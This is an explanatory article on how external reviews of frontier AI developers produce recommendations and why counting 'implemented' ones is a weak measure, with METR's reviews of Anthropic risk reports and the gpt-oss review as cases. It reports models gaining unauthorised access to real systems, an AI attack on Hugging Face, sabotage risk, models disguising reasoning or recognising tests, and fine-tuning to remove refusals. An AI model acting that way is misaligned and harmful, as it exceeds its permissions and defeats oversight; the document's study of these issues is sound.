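# Counting implemented recommendations as a measure of AI safety follow-through

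## External reviews of AI systems and the recommendations they produce

In an external review of an AI system, outside people or organisations examine the system or the company that develops it. These reviewers report the problems they find and often recommend ways to address them. The developer may later publish how many recommendations it implemented, and readers may take a high number as a sign that it listened.

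External reviews are now a regular part of releasing the most capable AI models, called frontier models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has shared its internal risk reports with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Private contracts govern much of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe these contracts as bespoke and say the public rarely sees their terms. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

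### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

In a methodology review, the reviewer examines how the developer ran its tests but does not repeat them. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download, because few groups outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise the experiments needed.

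Other reviewers start from a risk report, in which a developer argues how much danger its models pose, and judge whether the evidence supports that argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed one such report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

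An audit compares a system or a company against existing criteria, such as a technical standard or a law. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a narrow kind of audit, barring employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want much broader audits for frontier developers, in which auditors would verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They acknowledge that such audits need meaningful standards to measure against.

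Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a recent red-teaming exercise in which METR stress-tested the company's monitors, the tools that watch AI models for bad behaviour.

Much of the outside testing of AI systems is measurement, which may not produce any recommendations. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged a broad set of outside capability tests, including METR's "time horizon", an estimate of how long a task a model can complete. A developer can therefore invite a lot of scrutiny and still receive few recommendations.

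### From finding to verified fix

A finding is a problem or weakness that a reviewer reports. A recommendation is an action that the reviewer asks the developer to take in response. A single finding can lead to three recommendations, or to none. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues found that Anthropic's report could not confidently rule out misalignment, but this finding by itself does not specify what Anthropic should do next. A count of recommendations leaves out any finding that has no recommendation attached, however serious it is.

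To illustrate the stages a recommendation passes through, suppose a reviewer finds that a developer's monitoring software inspects only one in ten of the actions that AI agents take on the company's internal systems. The reviewer drafts a recommendation that the software inspect every action.

The developer then checks the draft's facts. It may reply that the true figure is one in five, or that its engineers replaced the software last month. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. It is hard to enforce a line between the two. A developer that persuades the reviewer to change "every action" to "a larger sample of actions" has made the recommendation much easier to implement without correcting any factual error.

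Several METR reviews publicly document this stage. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and redact any part of it. They wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. An appendix described the differences between the two. METR (2026) did the same with two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can compare the two texts to see what changed between the draft and final versions.

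A review may not be published as soon as its text is final. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. This delay makes sense when a finding describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it also means that some recommendations may be carried out before the public sees them and others may never be made public.

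The developer then accepts the recommendation, declines it, accepts part of it or offers a substitute. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which items it had adopted and explained why it left out the others. If the developer in the invented case accepts, its engineers extend the monitoring software to every action, and someone marks the item as closed. Closure means only that the developer has stopped tracking the recommendation, which may be because it finished the work, refused it or retired the system.

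In verification, someone who did not do the work checks that the developer took the action and that it solved the problem. The action might not solve the problem if, for example, the new software logs every action and raises alarms that nobody reads. A careful organisation verifies the fix before closing the item, but the sequence doesn't require this, and a developer can close an item on its own engineers' word. Even a verified fix can lapse, and Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

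### The implementation share

The usual way to condense all this into a figure is the implementation share:

**implementation share = recommendations counted as implemented ÷ all recommendations counted**

A developer that receives 20 recommendations and counts 15 of them as implemented has a share of 15/20, or 75%.

The share of recommendations implemented is an attractive measure because it is a single number that can be reported to a board, a journalist or a regulator in one sentence. Calculating it takes little work, since it requires only a list of recommendations and a label for each, with no new tests. Managers can also compare this year's figure with last year's, provided that the rules for counting have stayed the same.

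Taken literally, "we implemented most of the recommendations" means that the developer implemented more than half of them. In the example, any count from 11 to 20 would make it true. The reader does not learn who drew up the list of 20, what the developer accepted as "implemented", which items remain, or whether anyone checked. If the 15 finished items concern the wording of documents, and the request to inspect every agent action is among the five that remain, the 75% figure is accurate but the agents are monitored as poorly as before. The figure can also understate progress. A developer that carries out the one recommendation that matters and rejects ten trivial or mistaken ones has a share of 1/11, about 9%.

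### Who reviews frontier developers in late 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, developers generally had final approval over what reviewers could publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing, and treated anything they discovered by using unreleased models as the company's confidential information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public version after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

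Pressure for closer scrutiny rose when details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, reviewers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, welcomed the promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions.

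Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions, but it cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

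Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

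A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. When a reviewer has the right to report a redaction, readers can learn that something is missing, but they cannot judge the evidence and have to rely on the reviewer's word for how serious the redacted finding is.

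OpenAI's programme covers more organisations, with narrower assignments. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four on 16 November 2026:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
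- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for successful answers. The two have also agreed in outline on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will analyse models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. To Mowshowitz this looked a lot like contract work.
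- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, states that it takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *Apollo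 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

The publication terms are looser than those of 2025. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but according to the Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

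Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If Transluce makes recommendations about an internal-only model, the committee will see them but the public will not. The committee and the public could then correctly calculate different shares of recommendations implemented for the same review.

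## How recommendations to AI developers are tracked after delivery

Outsiders can learn what became of a reviewer's recommendations if the reviewer examines a revised version of the same document, if the developer announces fixes, or if they compare the published advice with what companies later do. OpenAI responded item by item to the recommendations for gpt-oss, but elsewhere the record is often less complete.

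### Reviewing a revised report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports leave a public record because METR published its opinion of successive drafts. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions, such as corrupting the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

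Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February draft, and a second METR review, under the same title, covers the March revision.

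METR rated each disagreement by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue introduced meaningful uncertainty about a supporting claim but left the conclusion standing, while a critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion itself. METR found no critical issues. It printed the full list in both reviews, so a reader can count the entries:

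| | February draft | Removed | March revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Issues already resolved in private correspondence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Anthropic's revision cleared 8 of the 23 issues (35%) that the two sides had not already resolved in correspondence. It cleared 40% of the minor issues and 25% of the significant ones. These are percentages of findings, so they cannot be used as the share of recommendations implemented.

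Anthropic could resolve most of these issues by rewriting the report. One of the two significant issues was that the report needed a clearer, ideally testable, description of the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The other was that an argument treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misalignment, when earlier stages of training might also produce it. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its current training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. Two of the minor issues were sentences whose reasoning METR could not find in the report. Anthropic could have added the reasoning or deleted the sentences, and METR did not record which it did.

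Most of the significant issues that remained would have taken research to resolve. METR thought that models could probably recognise Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It also wanted direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing its reasoning. One issue looked much easier to fix. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. Anthropic had stated this assumption in its summer 2025 report but left it out in 2026, and it was still missing from the March revision.

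A count of removed issues also misses partial progress. In February METR had two objections to Anthropic's claim that its staff and software could watch the channels through which AI agents might influence each other: text that looks harmless to a person might still affect a model, and a message that misled one agent might also mislead the AI monitor reading it. By March only the objection about the monitor remained, but the entry still counted as one minor issue.

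### The recommendations that stayed the same

All nine recommendations appeared in the same words in both reviews. METR suggested that Anthropic:

- use fine-tuning, a form of further training, to investigate how well models can disguise misaligned reasoning;
- find out whether better alignment scores come from broad training or from targeted fixes;
- investigate how often models recognise that they are in a test, and how this affects the results;
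- develop more rigorous ways to rule out dangerous capabilities than a survey of 16 employees;
- red-team its review processes, including the monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent;
- analyse how its staff use AI systems and what opportunities for sabotage this creates;
- reserve some alignment tests that nobody uses while improving the models;
- expand Claude Code monitoring from 10% coverage to nearly 100%;
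- use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

Anthropic had six days between receiving METR's draft and returning its revision, which was too little time to finish this work. The unchanged list shows that a developer can improve a document faster than the practices it describes, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic refused anything. METR also rated the severity of the issues but not the importance of the recommendations, so readers have to judge for themselves whether, for example, wider monitoring matters more than a reserved set of tests.

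### Expected corrections to the research-automation report

METR used a different procedure for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development. Anthropic argued, mainly from the survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating its researchers' work. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

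METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate research in a dangerous field. METR explained in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that, without this outside evidence, it would have requested much more information and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. The review lists no critical issues, so a reader who looked only for those would miss that METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

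METR sent Anthropic the original and updated reviews on the same day, 27 April. In the updated review, METR removed one significant and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones. The significant issue it removed concerned Anthropic's statement that none of the survey's 16 participants believed the model had reached the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to its tools. Five participants had at first given answers suggesting that it might have. Anthropic followed up with all five, but one never directly answered the question. The minor issue was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, and the report left out "modest".

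In one review, METR removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct them. In the earlier sabotage review, it had removed issues after reading a revised draft. The two reviews have a combined total of ten removed issues, including two that METR had not yet seen corrected.

METR said it would publish a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it makes the lack of a further review hard to interpret. Anthropic might have made the expected corrections, or METR might have thought any differences were too small to matter.

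The new recommendations mostly concerned the survey. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, describing how much access respondents had to the model, and using more neutral wording. It suggested other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

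These recommendations overlap with the earlier request for something more rigorous than the survey. If Anthropic replaced the survey with good tests, it would satisfy that request and make the advice about answer options irrelevant, but a simple count would still list that advice as unimplemented.

### Tracing the advice into the autumn

METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report in October and November 2026. The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, drew on that report alone, so the reviewers could do little to check independently whether Anthropic had changed its practices. For the November review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, and thought those models had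 plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Neither review opens with a status list for the spring recommendations, which would have been the easiest place for an outsider to find one.

A reader can also look for changes in the developer's own reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a detailed appendix on monitoring, for which METR had requested nearly full coverage. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which means METR's concern about this was still unresolved in August. But Anthropic organised the misalignment section around its own claims about risk, so anyone following a recommendation has to work out which claim it belongs to. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, and some of METR's advice on asking employees about the old threshold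 may no longer apply.

One recommendation was followed by an action that at least partly matched it. In February 2026, METR advised Anthropic to red-team its review processes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in March red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The two organisations may already have been planning the exercise when METR made the recommendation.

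Another change was not on the list of recommendations. In its spring reviews, METR wrote that it wanted developers to have a right to redact but no general veto over publication. Anthropic kept its veto in October, but for the November assessment METR reported only a right of redaction. Anthropic would get no credit for this change in a count of METR's numbered recommendations.

### Red-team findings as repair tickets

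A red-team finding can be much narrower than a disagreement about a risk report. The tester demonstrates a weakness and engineers try to remove it, often using a ticket, an entry in the company's tracking system that stays open until someone closes it. In principle, the company can easily count the tickets opened, closed with a repair, and closed without one, but outsiders seldom have all three figures.

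Charnock and colleagues write in their summary that the METR exercise at Anthropic uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This shows that the testing was productive, but calculating the share of vulnerabilities that were fixed would require an exact count.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes "some of the changes" the company had made over the previous month, after a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a further incident from its own testing. Anthropic said it was continuing its own analysis and planned an independent review by METR.

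The date shows that Anthropic had made these changes within about a month. The changes can't be counted, because the word "some" leaves open how many others Anthropic had made and how many it still thought necessary. Readers also can't tell from a list of changes which ones an outsider had requested, because a company also makes repairs on its own initiative.

The ticket model does not fit all the causes Anthropic gave for the incidents. The company blamed a failure of operational security, and in the July cases a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. An engineer can correct a configuration and close the ticket. Anthropic also blamed two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in earlier system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases. A tendency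 can weaken without disappearing, so it is much less clear when to mark it as fixed.

Reviewers investigating an incident may have too little access to compile a full list of what needs fixing. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This access allowed them to investigate what had happened, but they would have struggled to confirm that OpenAI had repaired every weakness.

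### Advice that no developer commissioned

Some recommendations come from organisations that no developer has hired. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes advice for each company in its AI Safety Index. Readers can compare editions and count the items that recur. A recurring item might mean that the company rejected the advice, hasn't finished the work, or made a change the graders couldn't see. A dropped item doesn't necessarily mean that the company followed the advice, since the graders' priorities may have changed.

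The GovAI paper provides a small test of this kind of tracking. Charnock and colleagues recommended that all frontier developers immediately begin hosting embedded evaluations, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did so within about two months. They also wanted the evaluations to run continuously. Anthropic's chief executive had committed to an ongoing arrangement, while OpenAI's assignments for Apollo Research and Transluce run for fixed periods.

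The paper called for the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers have. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to this than Transluce's does at OpenAI. The paper also called for detailed public reports at least once a quarter, but in early December it was still too soon to judge either company on that.

A score based on these comparisons would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, but the scorer would have to choose the labels, since neither company has agreed to the list. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the paper had influenced anyone, because both chief executives had promised embedded evaluation before the paper was published.

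### Proposals for a follow-up system

Charnock and colleagues also propose a system that would make tracking much easier. Evaluators' quarterly reports would include any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, then report periodically on its progress.

A reader with both documents could see where the two sides disagreed, for example if the developer described an item as finished and the evaluator still listed it as open. The comparison would depend heavily on what each side meant by "addressed". If a developer rejected a recommendation and carefully explained why, an evaluator could count that as addressing it and drop the item from the open list. To identify refusals by elimination, readers would also need the follow-up report to cover every recommendation.

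The proposal makes one senior employee who is responsible for safety formally accountable for reviewing the recommendations and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the system matured, particularly serious concerns could go to a government body if these internal routes had failed. Because the evaluators would be present continuously, they could also test whether a fix still worked months after the developer introduced it.

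The paper acknowledges that evaluators working on site are likely to see more commercially sensitive information, that developers may fear legal or reputational damage, and that the assessments take up staff time. Publishing recommendations that are still open can also reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The paper proposes giving developers a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction was material to the conclusions. Such redactions could still hide how many recommendations remained open.

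An internal audit function would approach the same problem from within the company. Internal auditors are staff or contractors who check whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that internal audit is already standard in listed companies and financial services. They found little evidence that checks on frontier developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

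In Gomez and colleagues' design, a chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The audits could cover the models themselves, the surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, including who may stop a release. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model to become outdated quickly because people discover new ways around its safeguards. They expect conclusions about monitoring and access controls to last longer, and conclusions about governance to last longest.

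A company might reasonably recheck a recommended change in board procedure once a year, but a repaired safeguard in a model needs rechecking much sooner. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit cycle would span more than three releases. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives, though these would disrupt the development and safety teams more.

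An in-house audit team exposes fewer secrets to outsiders than a fully outsourced one but raises more doubts about its independence. Gomez and colleagues also consider a mixed arrangement, in which an internal audit chief brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Any of these teams could keep a complete list of recommendations, including those too sensitive to publish, and give the board an exact count. The public would see that count only if the company or a regulator released it.

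## The gpt-oss review counted in different ways

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Users can train open-weight models further, and OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them later, so before the release it wanted to know how dangerous a hostile user could make such a model. It asked outside experts to review its methodology. OpenAI and METR, one of the reviewers, later published different counts of the recommendations OpenAI had implemented.

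### The experiment under review

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, then trained one version on biology and another on hacking exercises. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

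The researchers wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model came near "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on almost every internal test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either.

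The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has tested AI agents on real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. The draft's preliminary results came from another model, o4-mini, so the reviewers could still influence the main experiment. OpenAI asked only for advice it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

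### OpenAI's count

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. Those 11 included 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high urgency.

Subtraction shows that OpenAI acted on 2 of the 10 recommendations without the high-urgency label and did not act on 11 overall, 3 of them high-urgency. In an appendix, OpenAI describes those three and explains why it declined them, but it does not describe the other eight or give reasons for leaving them out.

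OpenAI later said it had explained its omissions. It may have explained them to the reviewers, since METR also mentions receiving reasons, but reasons for only 3 of the 11 are public.

The appendix also has only 10 entries under "Recommendations Implemented", although OpenAI counted 11. One entry may cover two recommendations. For example, the entry on a virology test describes both running a version without images, because gpt-oss can't read them, and switching to the final set of 322 questions.

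### METR's count

METR submitted 17 of the recommendations and marked 6 as high urgency. It published its own tally by type. "Elicitation" means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance with better training data or repeated attempts. METR's table has no total row, so the last line below adds up the others.

| Category | High-urgency items implemented | All items implemented |
|---|---|---|
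| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluation | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI did much better on elicitation than on additional evaluations, where it implemented a third of METR's suggestions. The four evaluations it left out were all lower-urgency items.

The five high-urgency items that METR accepts as implemented took different amounts of work. Two concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model reads a laboratory procedure with a serious error, learns how the experiment failed, and must explain the fix. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also built a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures that scientists had used themselves and had not been available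 online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into real laboratory procedures and trained the model to find them. The model still scored below the experts, which made the result more convincing evidence of a real limit. Wallace and colleagues attribute this dataset to their own early experiments, so OpenAI might have built it without METR's advice.

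The other three items mainly improved the reporting. OpenAI plotted how scores changed with more attempts, separated refusals from genuine failures, and described the attacker it assumed. It put off estimating the cost of such an attack, but both OpenAI and METR count the item about the attacker as implemented.

METR writes that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. OpenAI's model card doesn't break down its totals by reviewer, so readers can't see which nine. However, six of the ten entries in the card's list of implemented recommendations closely match METR's six high-urgency items. METR considers one of those six, a request for clear criteria, only partly addressed, which probably explains the whole difference between OpenAI's count of 9 and METR's count of 8.

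The published figures give seven different shares:

| Recommendations | Who judged them | Implemented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | OpenAI | 11 | 50% |
| The 12 high-urgency items | OpenAI | 9 | 75% |
| The other 10 | OpenAI | 2 | 20% |
| METR's 17 | OpenAI | 9 | 53% |
| METR's 17 | METR | 8 | 47% |
| METR's 6 high-urgency items | METR | 5 | 83% |
| METR's other 11 | METR | 3 | 27% |

OpenAI implemented most of METR's recommendations by its own count, but not by METR's. The result depends on the status of a single item.

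### Totals that do not add up

The figures from OpenAI and METR cannot both be simple counts of the same list. If each recommendation had its own entry, METR's 17 would leave 5 for SecureBio and Kang. METR rated 6 of its recommendations as high urgency, so the other 6 of OpenAI's 12 high-urgency items would have to come from those 5.

The adopted items raise the same problem. OpenAI adopted 11 items, 9 of them high-urgency. If 9 of the 11 came from METR, the other reviewers supplied only 2. But METR had only 6 high-urgency items, so the other reviewers would have had to supply at least 3.

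Overlapping advice could explain this. If METR and SecureBio suggested the same change, but METR rated it low urgency and SecureBio rated it high, OpenAI might have listed it once, as high urgency. OpenAI might also have combined several of METR's items into one entry, in which case more than five entries could have come from the others. Neither OpenAI nor METR explains how the lists correspond or gives separate figures for SecureBio or Kang.

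None of the three high-urgency items that OpenAI declined matches any of METR's six, so another reviewer probably labeled those three high-urgency. METR may still have made similar suggestions with lower urgency.

### The request for clear criteria

METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for rating a model as High and to justify both the criteria and the inclusion of ProtocolQA. OpenAI lists this item as implemented. It wrote in the appendix that it had clarified the criteria, kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, edited the paper, and rerun o3 on the test with certain websites blocked.

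METR agrees that OpenAI gave a reason for keeping ProtocolQA, which was that the test measured the ability to detect errors and the other tests could not. But METR found that OpenAI had not published clear criteria or justified them. OpenAI had instead said that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors.

METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how the pre-registration worked. The model card on OpenAI's website still lists the item as implemented.

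The item matters more than its one place in the count because a test score has no meaning for safety until someone decides which score is too high. The biology results in the OpenAI model card show how much depends on that decision:

| Test | Human comparison score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | All above |
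| Tacit knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | None above |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert) | All below |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (expert consensus) | All below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All below |

The tacit-knowledge test covers practical know-how that is hard to find in writing. An 80th-percentile expert scores higher than 80% of the experts tested. The consensus score uses the experts' most common answer.

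If a model counted as High for beating an 80th-percentile expert on any one test, every model in the comparison would qualify, because all scored above 63% on tacit knowledge. If it had to beat the experts on all four tests, none would. OpenAI published one part of the rule by describing 36.4% as an "indicative threshold" on TroubleshootingBench. Readers still don't know how many such thresholds a model must pass, or whether strong results on one test can outweigh weak results on another.

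OpenAI listed the recommendation to clarify the expert comparisons as implemented, but the comparison scores are still not entirely clear. In the model card, OpenAI describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the expert consensus, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an 80th-percentile expert. On tacit knowledge, the consensus and 80th-percentile scores differ by 17 percentage points.

The rating also affected the decision to release the model. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a commentary on the release, identifies an absolute limit in OpenAI's reasoning, that gpt-oss should not reach High, and a relative limit, that it should not be substantially more dangerous than existing open models. OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed within the relative limit, partly because the competing models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment.

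A relative limit alone is weak protection. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if none was much more capable than the last. Only an absolute limit would prevent that, and OpenAI's absolute limit depended on criteria that METR could not see.

Judgement can be a reasonable alternative to a fixed formula. METR acknowledges that OpenAI's answer was consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which allows holistic judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from AI Lab Watch, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. Judgement can also make a company more cautious, as when OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

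METR also concedes that permanent public thresholds would be awkward when a developer adds new tests. It suggests that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This would leave room for judgement while preventing a company from choosing its threshold after seeing the scores. It would be useful even when the policy itself changes. A year later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cybersecurity threshold.

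OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 account that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps" and that these "were addressed". METR's label of "partially addressed" is more accurate for the request about criteria, because OpenAI answered only one of the three parts and left out the one that would let an outsider interpret the results.

### The three high-urgency items OpenAI declined

OpenAI's published reasons make it possible to judge whether each refusal was sensible.

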